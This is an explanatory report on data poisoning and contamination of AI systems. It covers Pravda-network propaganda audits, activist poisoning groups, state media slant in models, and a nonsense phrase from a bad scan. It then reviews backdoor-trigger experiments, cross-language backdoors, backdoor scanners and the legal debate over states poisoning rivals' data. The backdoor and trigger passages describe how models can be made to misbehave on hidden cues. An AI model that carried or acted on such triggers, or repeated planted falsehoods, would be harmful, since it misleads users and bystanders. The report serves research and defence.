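False and slanted text has already reached places where AI developers collect data, some of it from propagandists and activists and some from a faulty scan. In each case, any of three things may have happened. The text may have entered a web archive or a training corpus, which researchers can check by searching it. A model may have learned the text, which they can test by giving the model the start of a passage to complete, or by training a model on the text and measuring what changes. Or a chatbot may only have read the text on the web while answering, which is called retrieval contamination and leaves the model unchanged. The best-known cases are mostly retrieval contamination, although news reports often describe the models involved as "infected" or "poisoned".

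### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder reported that one of the websites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic the group called LLM grooming.

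A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) took up the warning in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Working with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, they tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, which the chatbots repeated 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was known in Moscow, but not that the people who run Pravda had the same plan.

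Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On one day in April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda website in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of those answers used the citation to support the false claim.

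Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from questions NewsGuard had used. The other 20 came from questions the researchers wrote to match details found only in Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They conclude that the cause was a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly poor ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some real users have false assumptions or bad intentions, so its questions should reflect them.

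Data voids don't rule out deliberate manipulation. A propagandist may write about obscure subjects because nobody else does, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create a void artificially. This could work for a subject like the storage temperature of an uncommon vaccine. The study's sample was also small, since all 416 answers came from the same 13 questions in English.

Later audits used other claims and other chatbots. NewsGuard published two of them, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In the newest, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed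 the story was true.

| Audit | Chatbots | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 15 Pravda stories | Repeated 33% of the time |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | Pravda claims, in 13 questions | Supported in 5% of answers |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | 10 | Pravda claims | Not countered 24% of the time |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | Repeated more than 28% of the time |
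| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories | Debunked about 75% of the time |

These figures don't show a trend, because the auditors tested different claims and counted failures differently. The May 2025 audit, for instance, also counted it as a failure when a chatbot declined to answer.

NPR's comparison of chatbots with ordinary search is more useful for judging harm. Chatbots sometimes left a false story unchallenged, but the first page of search results contained only false accounts of it more often. Someone who switched from a search engine to a chatbot would therefore probably be no worse off. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the results themselves, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use.

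Most of the failures in these audits probably came from retrieval. NPR's stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, too late for most to have been in the pretraining data of chatbots tested that July. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false answers measured by NewsGuard had doubled in a year, after companies gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda websites in March 2025 but then began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site.

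As Copilot's switch suggests, blocking a list of websites is only a partial fix. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported these narratives, because many were on mainstream sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to Pravda cited as sources on Wikipedia. These citations could carry the network's claims into training data even where developers block its own sites.

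### A false death on DuckDuckGo

In June 2026, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Donald Trump was dead could get an AI-written answer saying he had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) puts the group's following at 46,000. In one post quoted by AdNews, Trump caught rabies from a bite by Vice President J.D. Vance, who then died aged 205. Reddit told AdNews it had not acted against the group because the group's posts are clearly satire.

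*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) blames both the activists and the AI's poor handling of its sources. It says the company's AI search tool and chatbot use Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Small 3 and three OpenAI models. Neither report says which model wrote the answer, or whether the same models repeated the story in other services.

Very probably none of them had learned the story in training, because Dellinger's article appeared 18 days after the supposed death and developers need months to train and release a model. By August the false answer seemed to be gone.

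A falsehood can reach several companies' models without any shared training data if a service gives them all access to the same posts. Switching to another company's model might not have helped DuckDuckGo. The activists oppose AI in general, but the company they embarrassed had launched a browser extension for AI-free search that same month.

### From the archive to the model

Pravda's articles could do more lasting harm if developers trained on them. Many are in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that a model learned them. DFRLab couldn't test this with the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because its knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

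DFRLab found that Meta's model had memorised a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The article spread a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. Given the opening, the model completed the rest almost word for word. This is strong evidence that Meta trained on the article, but a model that can complete an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when asked about the subject. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" goes further than its evidence about the model's answers.

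At least one team of developers has acted without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the model's developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including Pravda's, and filtered other Russian text by topic. They believed they were the first to filter training data for state propaganda in this way.

Openly published state media make up a much larger share of training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in the English and multilingual FineWeb corpora, or 58 million after removing duplicates. The count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

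Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise since 2024 to publishers, most of them independent, opting out of web crawling, which left controlled outlets with a larger share of what remained. Some of the rise depends on the classification used. The researchers applied a 2025 classification to every year, and it counts US government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

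State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages. More than half of those Uyghur pages, or roughly one in ten of all Uyghur pages, came from outlets under government control. A developer who removed them would lose much of the little Uyghur text there is.

### Poison Fountain

Activists have been more open than governments about wanting to damage models. Poison Fountain, which drew press attention in January 2026, offers website owners a stream of faulty code and text to feed to AI crawlers. Its anonymous organisers have stated that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies.

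The service depends heavily on one developer, who wrote more than half the posts in its Reddit group. Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, each of which took effect automatically on every participating website. Zhang and colleagues also describe a separate program that packages the faulty code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, where AI developers collect code for training.

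There is little sign so far that the volunteers' websites have got this material into public archives. The 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl all came from the developer's own feed, and Zhang and colleagues found no record there of the one independent site they checked. All ten archived code documents passed a public filter for training code.

Some volunteers' sites may be hard to find in the archive because they are marked off-limits to crawlers. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, creates poisoned pages but by default lists them in robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers are meant to avoid, so only crawlers that ignore the file should collect them. The main feed has no such warning, because it returns generated material in response to every request, even one for robots.txt.

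Nobody appears to have measured an effect of Poison Fountain on a trained model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train one on its output. Fourteen documents are far fewer than the 250 in the backdoor experiment, which all paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain generates new text and code for each request, so its errors are less likely to train a model toward any single behavior.

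### Chinese state media in American models

There is better evidence that trained models were changed by text that nobody is known to have written for them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

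They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, the multilingual web corpus, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Much of the scripted text had evidently spread to other sites, so a developer who blocked the known government and news sites would still have kept most of it. This is stronger evidence that copying can carry text into training data than DeepSeek's remark about OpenAI's answers.

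The researchers tested whether commercial models had trained on this material by giving five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. That was at least as often as they completed phrases typical of CulturaX, so they had probably seen the state media phrases in training.

The next experiment tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The team continued pretraining copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each model standard post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics.

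After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had the same but weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not. Answers in other languages also shifted, most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap with simplified Chinese.

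This experiment shows that state media can slant a model's output, but it probably exaggerates how much they do so in practice. The model had seen little Chinese and was trained on the 6,400 articles in one block at the end of pretraining, whereas a commercial developer would mix them with far more text. Post-training in English may also have done little to correct a slant in Chinese. That could be why the slant survived, while the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded.

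Waight and colleagues looked for the same slant in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about half, as expected by chance. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure was higher for bigger models: 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

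The pattern extends beyond China. The team tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government tended to be in that language compared with English. This is a correlation, and ordinary citizens may also write more favourably about their government than foreigners do. The researchers accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all of them.

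They call the influence so far "indirect and unintentional", which means it was not data poisoning. Chinese officials presumably wrote the scripts for Chinese readers. But two American companies' models appear to have absorbed the slant, and anyone who asks them about China in Chinese may get slanted answers, including people far from China. Deliberately poisoned data could reach models and their users in the same way.

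In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues examined public information about vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. They found signs that health authorities can influence models too, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. This influence usually helps hospitals in those countries. But the finding also suggests that a model's answers about vaccines can depend on a few official pages, which makes a convincing false page more dangerous.

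A model's slant alone is weak evidence of who contaminated its data. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open-weight models that developers had adapted from one shared base for different language communities. The model for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when asked in Russian, and the one for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Anyone who tried to identify a poisoner from these answers would probably have reached the wrong conclusion.

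### A phrase from a bad scan

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real scientific technique. The phrase arose when software digitising two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. It appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

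For *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) gave language models extracts from the original papers to see how the models would continue them. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. In GPT-3.5 the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. The researchers also found it in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

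Researchers compared what is known about these models' training data and concluded that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" most likely came from Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that shared use of Common Crawl could explain why the phrase appears in both companies' models. But the full training data are secret, and the companies may have picked up the phrase from different copies.

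Completing an old paper also shows only that the models learned the phrase, not how often they would use it to answer a scientist's question. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 published papers, and it had become more frequent in the 2020s. AI writing tools may have contributed, but so may mistranslation and companies that sell fake research papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reported that the publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of its papers. Elsevier later issued a correction.

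The mistake has lasted through several generations of OpenAI's models. Developers could filter out text containing the exact phrase, but this would also remove articles that explain the mistake. Before the phrase became known, hardly any text would have contradicted it.

### Nightshade

Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures to disrupt image models that train on them. The changes are small, and the pictures still look normal to people. *GLEAN* (2024) explains that an image model instead detects features that don't match the caption. A model trained on enough of these pictures learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of image.

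Nightshade's developers report that, in experiments on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, fewer than 100 pictures altered with the tool could corrupt the model's response to a given prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release, but nobody appears to have shown that their altered pictures damaged a model that a company put into use.

Researchers have since found ways to undo such changes. Much of the early work was on Glaze, an earlier tool by the same developers that protects an artist's style. Adding random noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an image model removed Glaze's changes, though the developers replied that this also reduced the picture's quality.

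A newer method, LightShed, also works on changes like Nightshade's. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it does so. A neural network estimates the change that the tool made to a picture. If the estimate's entropy, a measure of how varied it is, exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the estimated change:

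cleaned picture = protected picture − estimated change

This works because protection tools leave fairly regular patterns, which a network can learn to recognise. Hobbyists have had some success too. Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts about removing such protections or training on protected pictures in Reddit groups that support or debate AI. In 14 of them, the writer reported a removal tool, removal code, or a training test in which the protection failed.

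Cleaning pictures is an extra step, so the large companies that artists mainly oppose might avoid damage that affects a student who downloads the same collection.

### Has a state harmed bystanders in this way?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state poisoning a rival's model through public data and harming third parties. The Pravda network comes closest, because its operators may well want to influence AI systems. But the audits mostly found chatbots retrieving its articles from the web rather than repeating them from training data. The network also makes its articles available to any model, with no sign that it is targeting a particular rival.

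The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a case would be hard to confirm. Investigators would have to find the planted text, show that a model had learned it, identify who planted it and trace some harm to the model's answer. Companies disclose too little about their training data to make this easy. Victims may also not suspect poisoning. A pharmacist who got the wrong vaccine storage temperature from a model would most likely assume it had made an ordinary mistake.

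There is better evidence that contamination can spread between companies. The scanning error and the Chinese state phrases both turned up in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither involved an attack on either company. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that has little other text online and is spoken mainly in one country. If they are right, a campaign in such a language could affect its speakers through many companies' models, while English-speaking users of those models notice almost nothing.

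## Can poison in public data be aimed at one party?

A state that poisons public data has good reason to spare bystanders, because its own companies and allies train on the same web. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that a poisoner can choose its victims. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, he proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. The post gives only his own views.

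Under Conti's plan, the president would approve the operations and Congress would receive notice of them. A poisoned enemy drone, for example, might fail to recognise American vehicles. To protect civilians, planners would corrupt only systems with a military purpose and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Conti expects poisoning to make errors more likely, not certain. He still thinks it worthwhile, because poisoning takes few resources and detecting it takes many.

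He thinks the surest route is an AI engineer who works for the adversary and secretly helps the United States, though this is also the hardest and riskiest. Agents could also gain access to a foreign laboratory, a university, a defence contractor or a store of training data. This is the strongest case for aimed poisoning, but the insider provides much of the accuracy in targeting.

Conti also admits that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military and related systems rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He treats this as a risk of retaliation and doesn't discuss whether poison released by the United States could reach its own systems through the same sources. An attacker without an insider has to publish the poison where anyone can collect it, then find some other way to limit who is harmed.

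### A rare trigger

A backdoor affects only users who type its trigger, provided that nothing else activates it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. The model usually still refused harmful requests that ended with a similar-looking phrase.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, got a less clear-cut result with the same model. Their trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, five tokens in all, and they tested random selections of those tokens. Three of the five were often enough to set off the backdoor in Llama. In a much smaller Google model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token worked about half the time. Even a vertical bar alone could work, so a user might set off the backdoor by pasting in a table. A Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini, was more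 resistant. The team found no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method, so an attacker can't easily predict how precise a trigger will be in someone else's model.

Other experiments also give mixed results on whether a phrase that only resembles the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that "seriously" alone worked far less well than the planted phrase "tell me seriously". But Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, got harmful answers from two 7-billion-parameter models with variants made by splitting up the original triggers. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), researchers planted words such as "slowly" as triggers for a robot vehicle. The unplanted words "tardily" and "slower" also worked over 75%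 of the time, although the vehicle had to see a visual trigger as well. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that require several triggers at once, which sharply reduces accidental activation.

Accidents matter because bystanders greatly outnumber the target:

share of activations that hit the target = A ÷ (A + B)

Here A is the number of the army's requests that contain the trigger, and B is the number of everyone else's. A trigger can be very rare in ordinary use and still affect as many requests from bystanders as from army staff. In an invented example, army staff make 10,000 requests a day and one in 100 contains the trigger, so A is 100. If the public makes a billion requests a day and one in ten million contains the trigger, B is also 100, and half of the activations hit bystanders. If the attacker also requires a second phrase, which appears in one in 1,000 ordinary requests independently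 of the trigger, B falls to 0.1. A also falls, to 50, if only half of the army's triggered requests contain the second phrase.

Another drawback of a trigger that nobody types by accident is that the target doesn't type it either. Such a trigger works best when the attacker can show it to the model, for example by painting a pattern on its own vehicles for an enemy drone to see. That fits Conti's example, but such a drone probably learns from military data that the attacker can't poison through a web page. To affect a logistics model through public data, the attacker needs a phrase that army staff already use, such as the name of a unit or a weapon, but journalists, historians and allied armies use those names too.

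### The target's language

An attacker could use the target's language as the trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called BadLingual that can make a model give biased or wrong answers to anyone who writes in German and normal answers to everyone else. Such an attack can affect anyone who writes in the chosen language, and most of those people are civilians. An attacker who chose Russian would also affect Russian speakers in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Israel.

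Poison in one language can also affect users of another. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, an open-weight multilingual model, on examples in 12 languages. It poisoned a fifth of the Portuguese and Vietnamese examples so that the sentence "I like this topic" would make the model produce a line of hate speech, then tested translations of that sentence. The attack worked 71.3% of the time on average, and more than 98% of the time in several languages with no poisoned examples, including English, Russian and Chinese. A similar attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o worked 99% of the time on average across 26 languages.

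How far a backdoor spreads from one language to others varies greatly between models. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) trained three models to rate how toxic a sentence is. They poisoned 3.3% of the data in one language at a time, out of six, using the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger. Their published averages include the poisoned language, which makes the backdoor appear to spread more than it did. The last column of the table leaves that language out.

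| Model | Average success in all six languages | Average success in the five unpoisoned languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.6% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 11% |
| Aya 8B | 13.5% | 1% |

Even in Gemma, poison in Hindi hardly affected the other languages. A backdoor can therefore stay within one language in some models, but the attacker would need to know which models the target and the bystanders use. Both studies poisoned fine-tuning data, and the pattern may differ for pretraining. The experiment with Chinese state media used continued pretraining, and it shifted answers in traditional Chinese, the script that Taiwan uses.

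### A specialised subject

False text about a narrow subject mainly misleads people who ask about that subject. The subject has to matter to the army, though, and much of what armies need to know is useful to civilians. The vaccine example has this problem, because hospitals probably ask about storage temperatures more often than armies do.

False text about a more military subject, such as how to maintain a particular tank, would not affect the hospital. But allied armies may operate the same tank, and people who clear mines or report on wars also ask about weapons. The targeted army is more likely to have its own manuals on this subject and to check the model's answers against them, so the false text may mostly mislead people who don't have access to the manuals.

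### A source only the target uses

An attacker could plant poison in a source that only the target collects, such as an obscure archive or forum. Comparisons of Arabic, Turkish and Hindi corpora have found that some text appears in only one public corpus. But an outsider can't see what companies put in their private corpora, and a source that one developer uses today may later become part of a merged collection.

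An attacker with access to the target's own training can aim much better. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made one person's voice the trigger for speech models. Their main experiment used two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. Whisper-medium, OpenAI's transcription model, then transcribed 90.2% of new clips of Dench as "I am hacked", compared with only 1.7% of clips of other people from the same collection.

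Even this attack affected bystanders. On another set of recordings, Whisper-medium got 13.2% of words wrong, up from 6.7%, although none of those recordings set off the backdoor. One version of Qwen, Alibaba's model, gave the planted phrase for 26% of the same recordings, though the figure varied widely between training runs. The attacker also needs access to fine-tuning, which public data doesn't provide.

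An insider can't contain the poison if the target publishes its model. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for instance, release open-weight models that companies abroad build on. A backdoor that a foreign agent planted in one of these models could reach hospitals in the agent's own country.

### Timing

An attacker might plant poison shortly before the target collects its data and delete it soon afterwards. Developers who crawl the web later would miss it. But the attacker can't delete any copy in Common Crawl's archive, which developers may keep using for years.

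Hershkovitz worries more about backdoors that stay dormant until a war. The trigger might be a pattern on enemy vehicles, a prompt that only a command system would receive, or radio interference that occurs only in a conflict. A hospital far from the fighting would probably not be affected, but civilian systems near the fighting could meet some of the same conditions just when people most depend on those systems.

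Waiting also makes the attack less certain to work, because the target may replace the model or further training may weaken the backdoor. The attacker can't check whether the backdoor still works without showing the trigger to the target's system, which might reveal the attack.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two well-known computer attacks had very different effects on bystanders. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It infected about 100,000 computers in many countries, but it did damage only where particular Siemens industrial controllers were running motors at particular speeds.

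Malware can spread beyond its target even when it starts in a source that only the target seems to use. NotPetya began in June 2017 in an update to Ukrainian tax software, but foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used the software, and the malware spread through their networks by itself. It disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, and many other companies. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military, though NotPetya also hit Russian companies.

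A backdoor in shared data resembles Stuxnet in that many models could carry it but few would misbehave. However, Stuxnet's developers wrote its conditions in code, which a computer follows exactly. A poisoner can only supply examples, and someone else's model may learn a looser condition from them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which summarizes work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, lists this fuzziness as a difference between backdoors in models and in software.

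Poison without a trigger is closer to NotPetya, because it can affect anyone who uses a model trained on it. Unlike NotPetya, it doesn't copy itself between machines, so developers have months to catch it before they release a new model. It is also less likely to disable a whole system. But repair may be harder, because a developer may have to retrain the model, while a company can restore a computer from a backup.

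### The cost of a backdoor nobody triggers

Companies outside Natanz with Stuxnet on their computers escaped the sabotage but still had to find and remove the worm. A hospital could be in a similar position if its model carries a backdoor meant for an army. As long as nobody uses the trigger, the model's answers may be as good as they would be without the backdoor. But once the hospital hears of the attack, it needs to find out whether its model has the backdoor and what could trigger it.

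Some models can be checked for backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often include pieces of those examples. It then looks for repeated strings and tests whether each one changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. The team found working triggers in a range of models, with few false alarms.

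Only someone who has the model's files can run the scanner. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The team planted its test backdoors through fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to poison from pretraining. A backdoor that responds to a topic can be especially hard to find by sampling. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

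Anyone else who has the model's files could also look for the trigger. If criminals found it, they could attack a company that runs the same open-weight model, even if the backdoor was meant for an army, and the original attacker couldn't stop them.

A backdoor may also do some harm when its trigger is absent. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training a model on a harmful trigger can make its behaviour worse in other situations. The paper therefore studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

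Suspicion alone can do harm. Hershkovitz warns that leaders who suspect poisoning may slow their decisions, overrule their AI systems or stop using them. Conti wants to have this effect on an enemy, and sees the expense of detecting poison as an advantage. If the poison is in public data, bystanders face the same doubts and some of the same expense, however narrow the trigger is. Conti accepts that poisoning could reduce trust in AI worldwide, but thinks national security and the safety of American troops justify it.

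### Who is most exposed without being a target?

Graf and colleagues expect poison to be a particular problem for people who use languages with little text online. Suppose an attacker publishes 300 false pages on a subject. If there are 10,000 accurate pages in English, the false ones make up about 3% of the total. In a language with only 100 accurate pages, they make up 75%.

Data filters also tend to work less well in these languages, because developers designed most of them for languages with plenty of text, as He and colleagues point out. Since backdoors can cross between languages, an attacker might poison text in a poorly filtered language to plant a backdoor in a model whose main users speak English or Chinese. Speakers of the poorly filtered language could then suffer even though the attacker had no interest in them.

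Developers who publish their data recipes, such as the Olmo team, are exposed in a different way because attackers can practise against their filters. Graf and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much this helps an attacker.

Even so, an attacker whose real target keeps its filters secret can practise only on public ones. Any improvement in the attack would work most reliably against the universities and non-profits that published their filters. It would work against the army's contractor only if its secret filters happened to be similar.

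## What does international law say about poisoning shared data?

No treaty mentions data poisoning, so lawyers apply general rules. In peacetime, the main ones concern force, intervention and sovereignty. International humanitarian law also governs conduct in armed conflict. Poisoning does not fit well into either set of rules, because a state can plant poisoned data in peacetime and the harm may appear years later, during a war or in a country that has no part in it.

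According to EEAS, the EU told a UN meeting in July 2026 that more than 100 states had set out their views on international law in cyberspace, individually or as a group. But *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), which surveys national positions for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports none about AI training data. Lawyers who write about poisoning therefore argue mostly by analogy.

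### Force and intervention

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, except with consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence. NATO members that have published a view agree that a cyber operation is a use of force if its consequences are comparable to those of conventional force, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Bringing down an aircraft would meet that test, but publishing several hundred false web pages would not, at least when the pages first appear.

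The rule against intervention prohibits a state from coercing another, even without force, in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. The usual example is tampering with an election. Poisoning seldom looks like coercion, because a government that doesn't know its model is faulty isn't under pressure to choose anything. Kurosaki (2026) concludes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that covertly manipulating training data falls outside the rule even on the broad reading that Britain favours.

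### Sovereignty

States disagree more sharply about sovereignty. France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory violates that state's sovereignty, even if it does no damage. Most Western states accept sovereignty as a binding rule but say a violation requires an effect, such as physical damage, loss of function or interference with a government's core tasks. Britain doesn't accept that such a rule exists yet in cyberspace.

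The United States has avoided a clear answer. In the lecture *International Law and Cyberspace*, the State Department's acting legal adviser, Visek (2024), repeated a predecessor's statement that remote operations on another state's devices are not unlawful in themselves, particularly if they have little or no effect.

Kurosaki argues that poisoning exposes a weakness in the effects-based test. The owner of a model with a backdoor may be unable to show any loss of function for months or years, until someone uses the trigger. He thinks the French and African view fits poisoning better, because it treats the intrusion itself as the violation.

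That would help a developer whose servers a foreign spy has broken into. It would help much less with shared data, because anyone can edit a wiki, post a comment, buy an expired domain or publish a web page without breaking in. Kurosaki's evidence that poisoning is practical includes the $60 estimate by Carlini and colleagues, but that was the price of buying expired domains, an attack that even the strictest view of sovereignty probably wouldn't cover.

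### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful sabotage

In *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023), American law professors Corn and Jensen argue that the United States could sabotage the data China uses to develop AI without breaking international law. They don't recommend doing so. They summarize their argument in *Attacking Big Data*, a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War.

They think poisoning would rarely count as force. Whether it counts as intervention depends on the saboteur's aim, so an operation that slows China's research without dictating its choices might not be coercive. As with espionage, they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. "Carefully crafted" operations could therefore be lawful, though that may depend on the source of the data and its value to AI development.

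Corn and Jensen also rule out two excuses for the sabotage. China's AI research is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States couldn't claim self-defence. In most cases the research isn't a prohibited intervention either, which makes it hard to call the sabotage a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Without either excuse, the operation itself would have to be lawful.

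The summary considers only China's data. If other countries use the same data, the argument has to hold for each of them too. This is easy to show for intervention, which requires coercion, because a state can't coerce a bystander by accident. It is harder for sovereignty, because most NATO members would probably treat an operation that causes substantial harm on a state's territory, such as injury or death, as a violation, and ComplexDiscovery mentions no requirement that the attacker targeted that state.

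The argument therefore looks sound when the data is poisoned but may fail later, when a patient in a third country is hurt. The attacking state couldn't then excuse the harm as a countermeasure, because a state may take countermeasures only against the state that broke the law. The attacker would also have to control who trains on the data for the operation to be "carefully crafted" in the sense Corn and Jensen need, and an attacker who uses a public source can't do that.

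### When is poisoning an "attack"?

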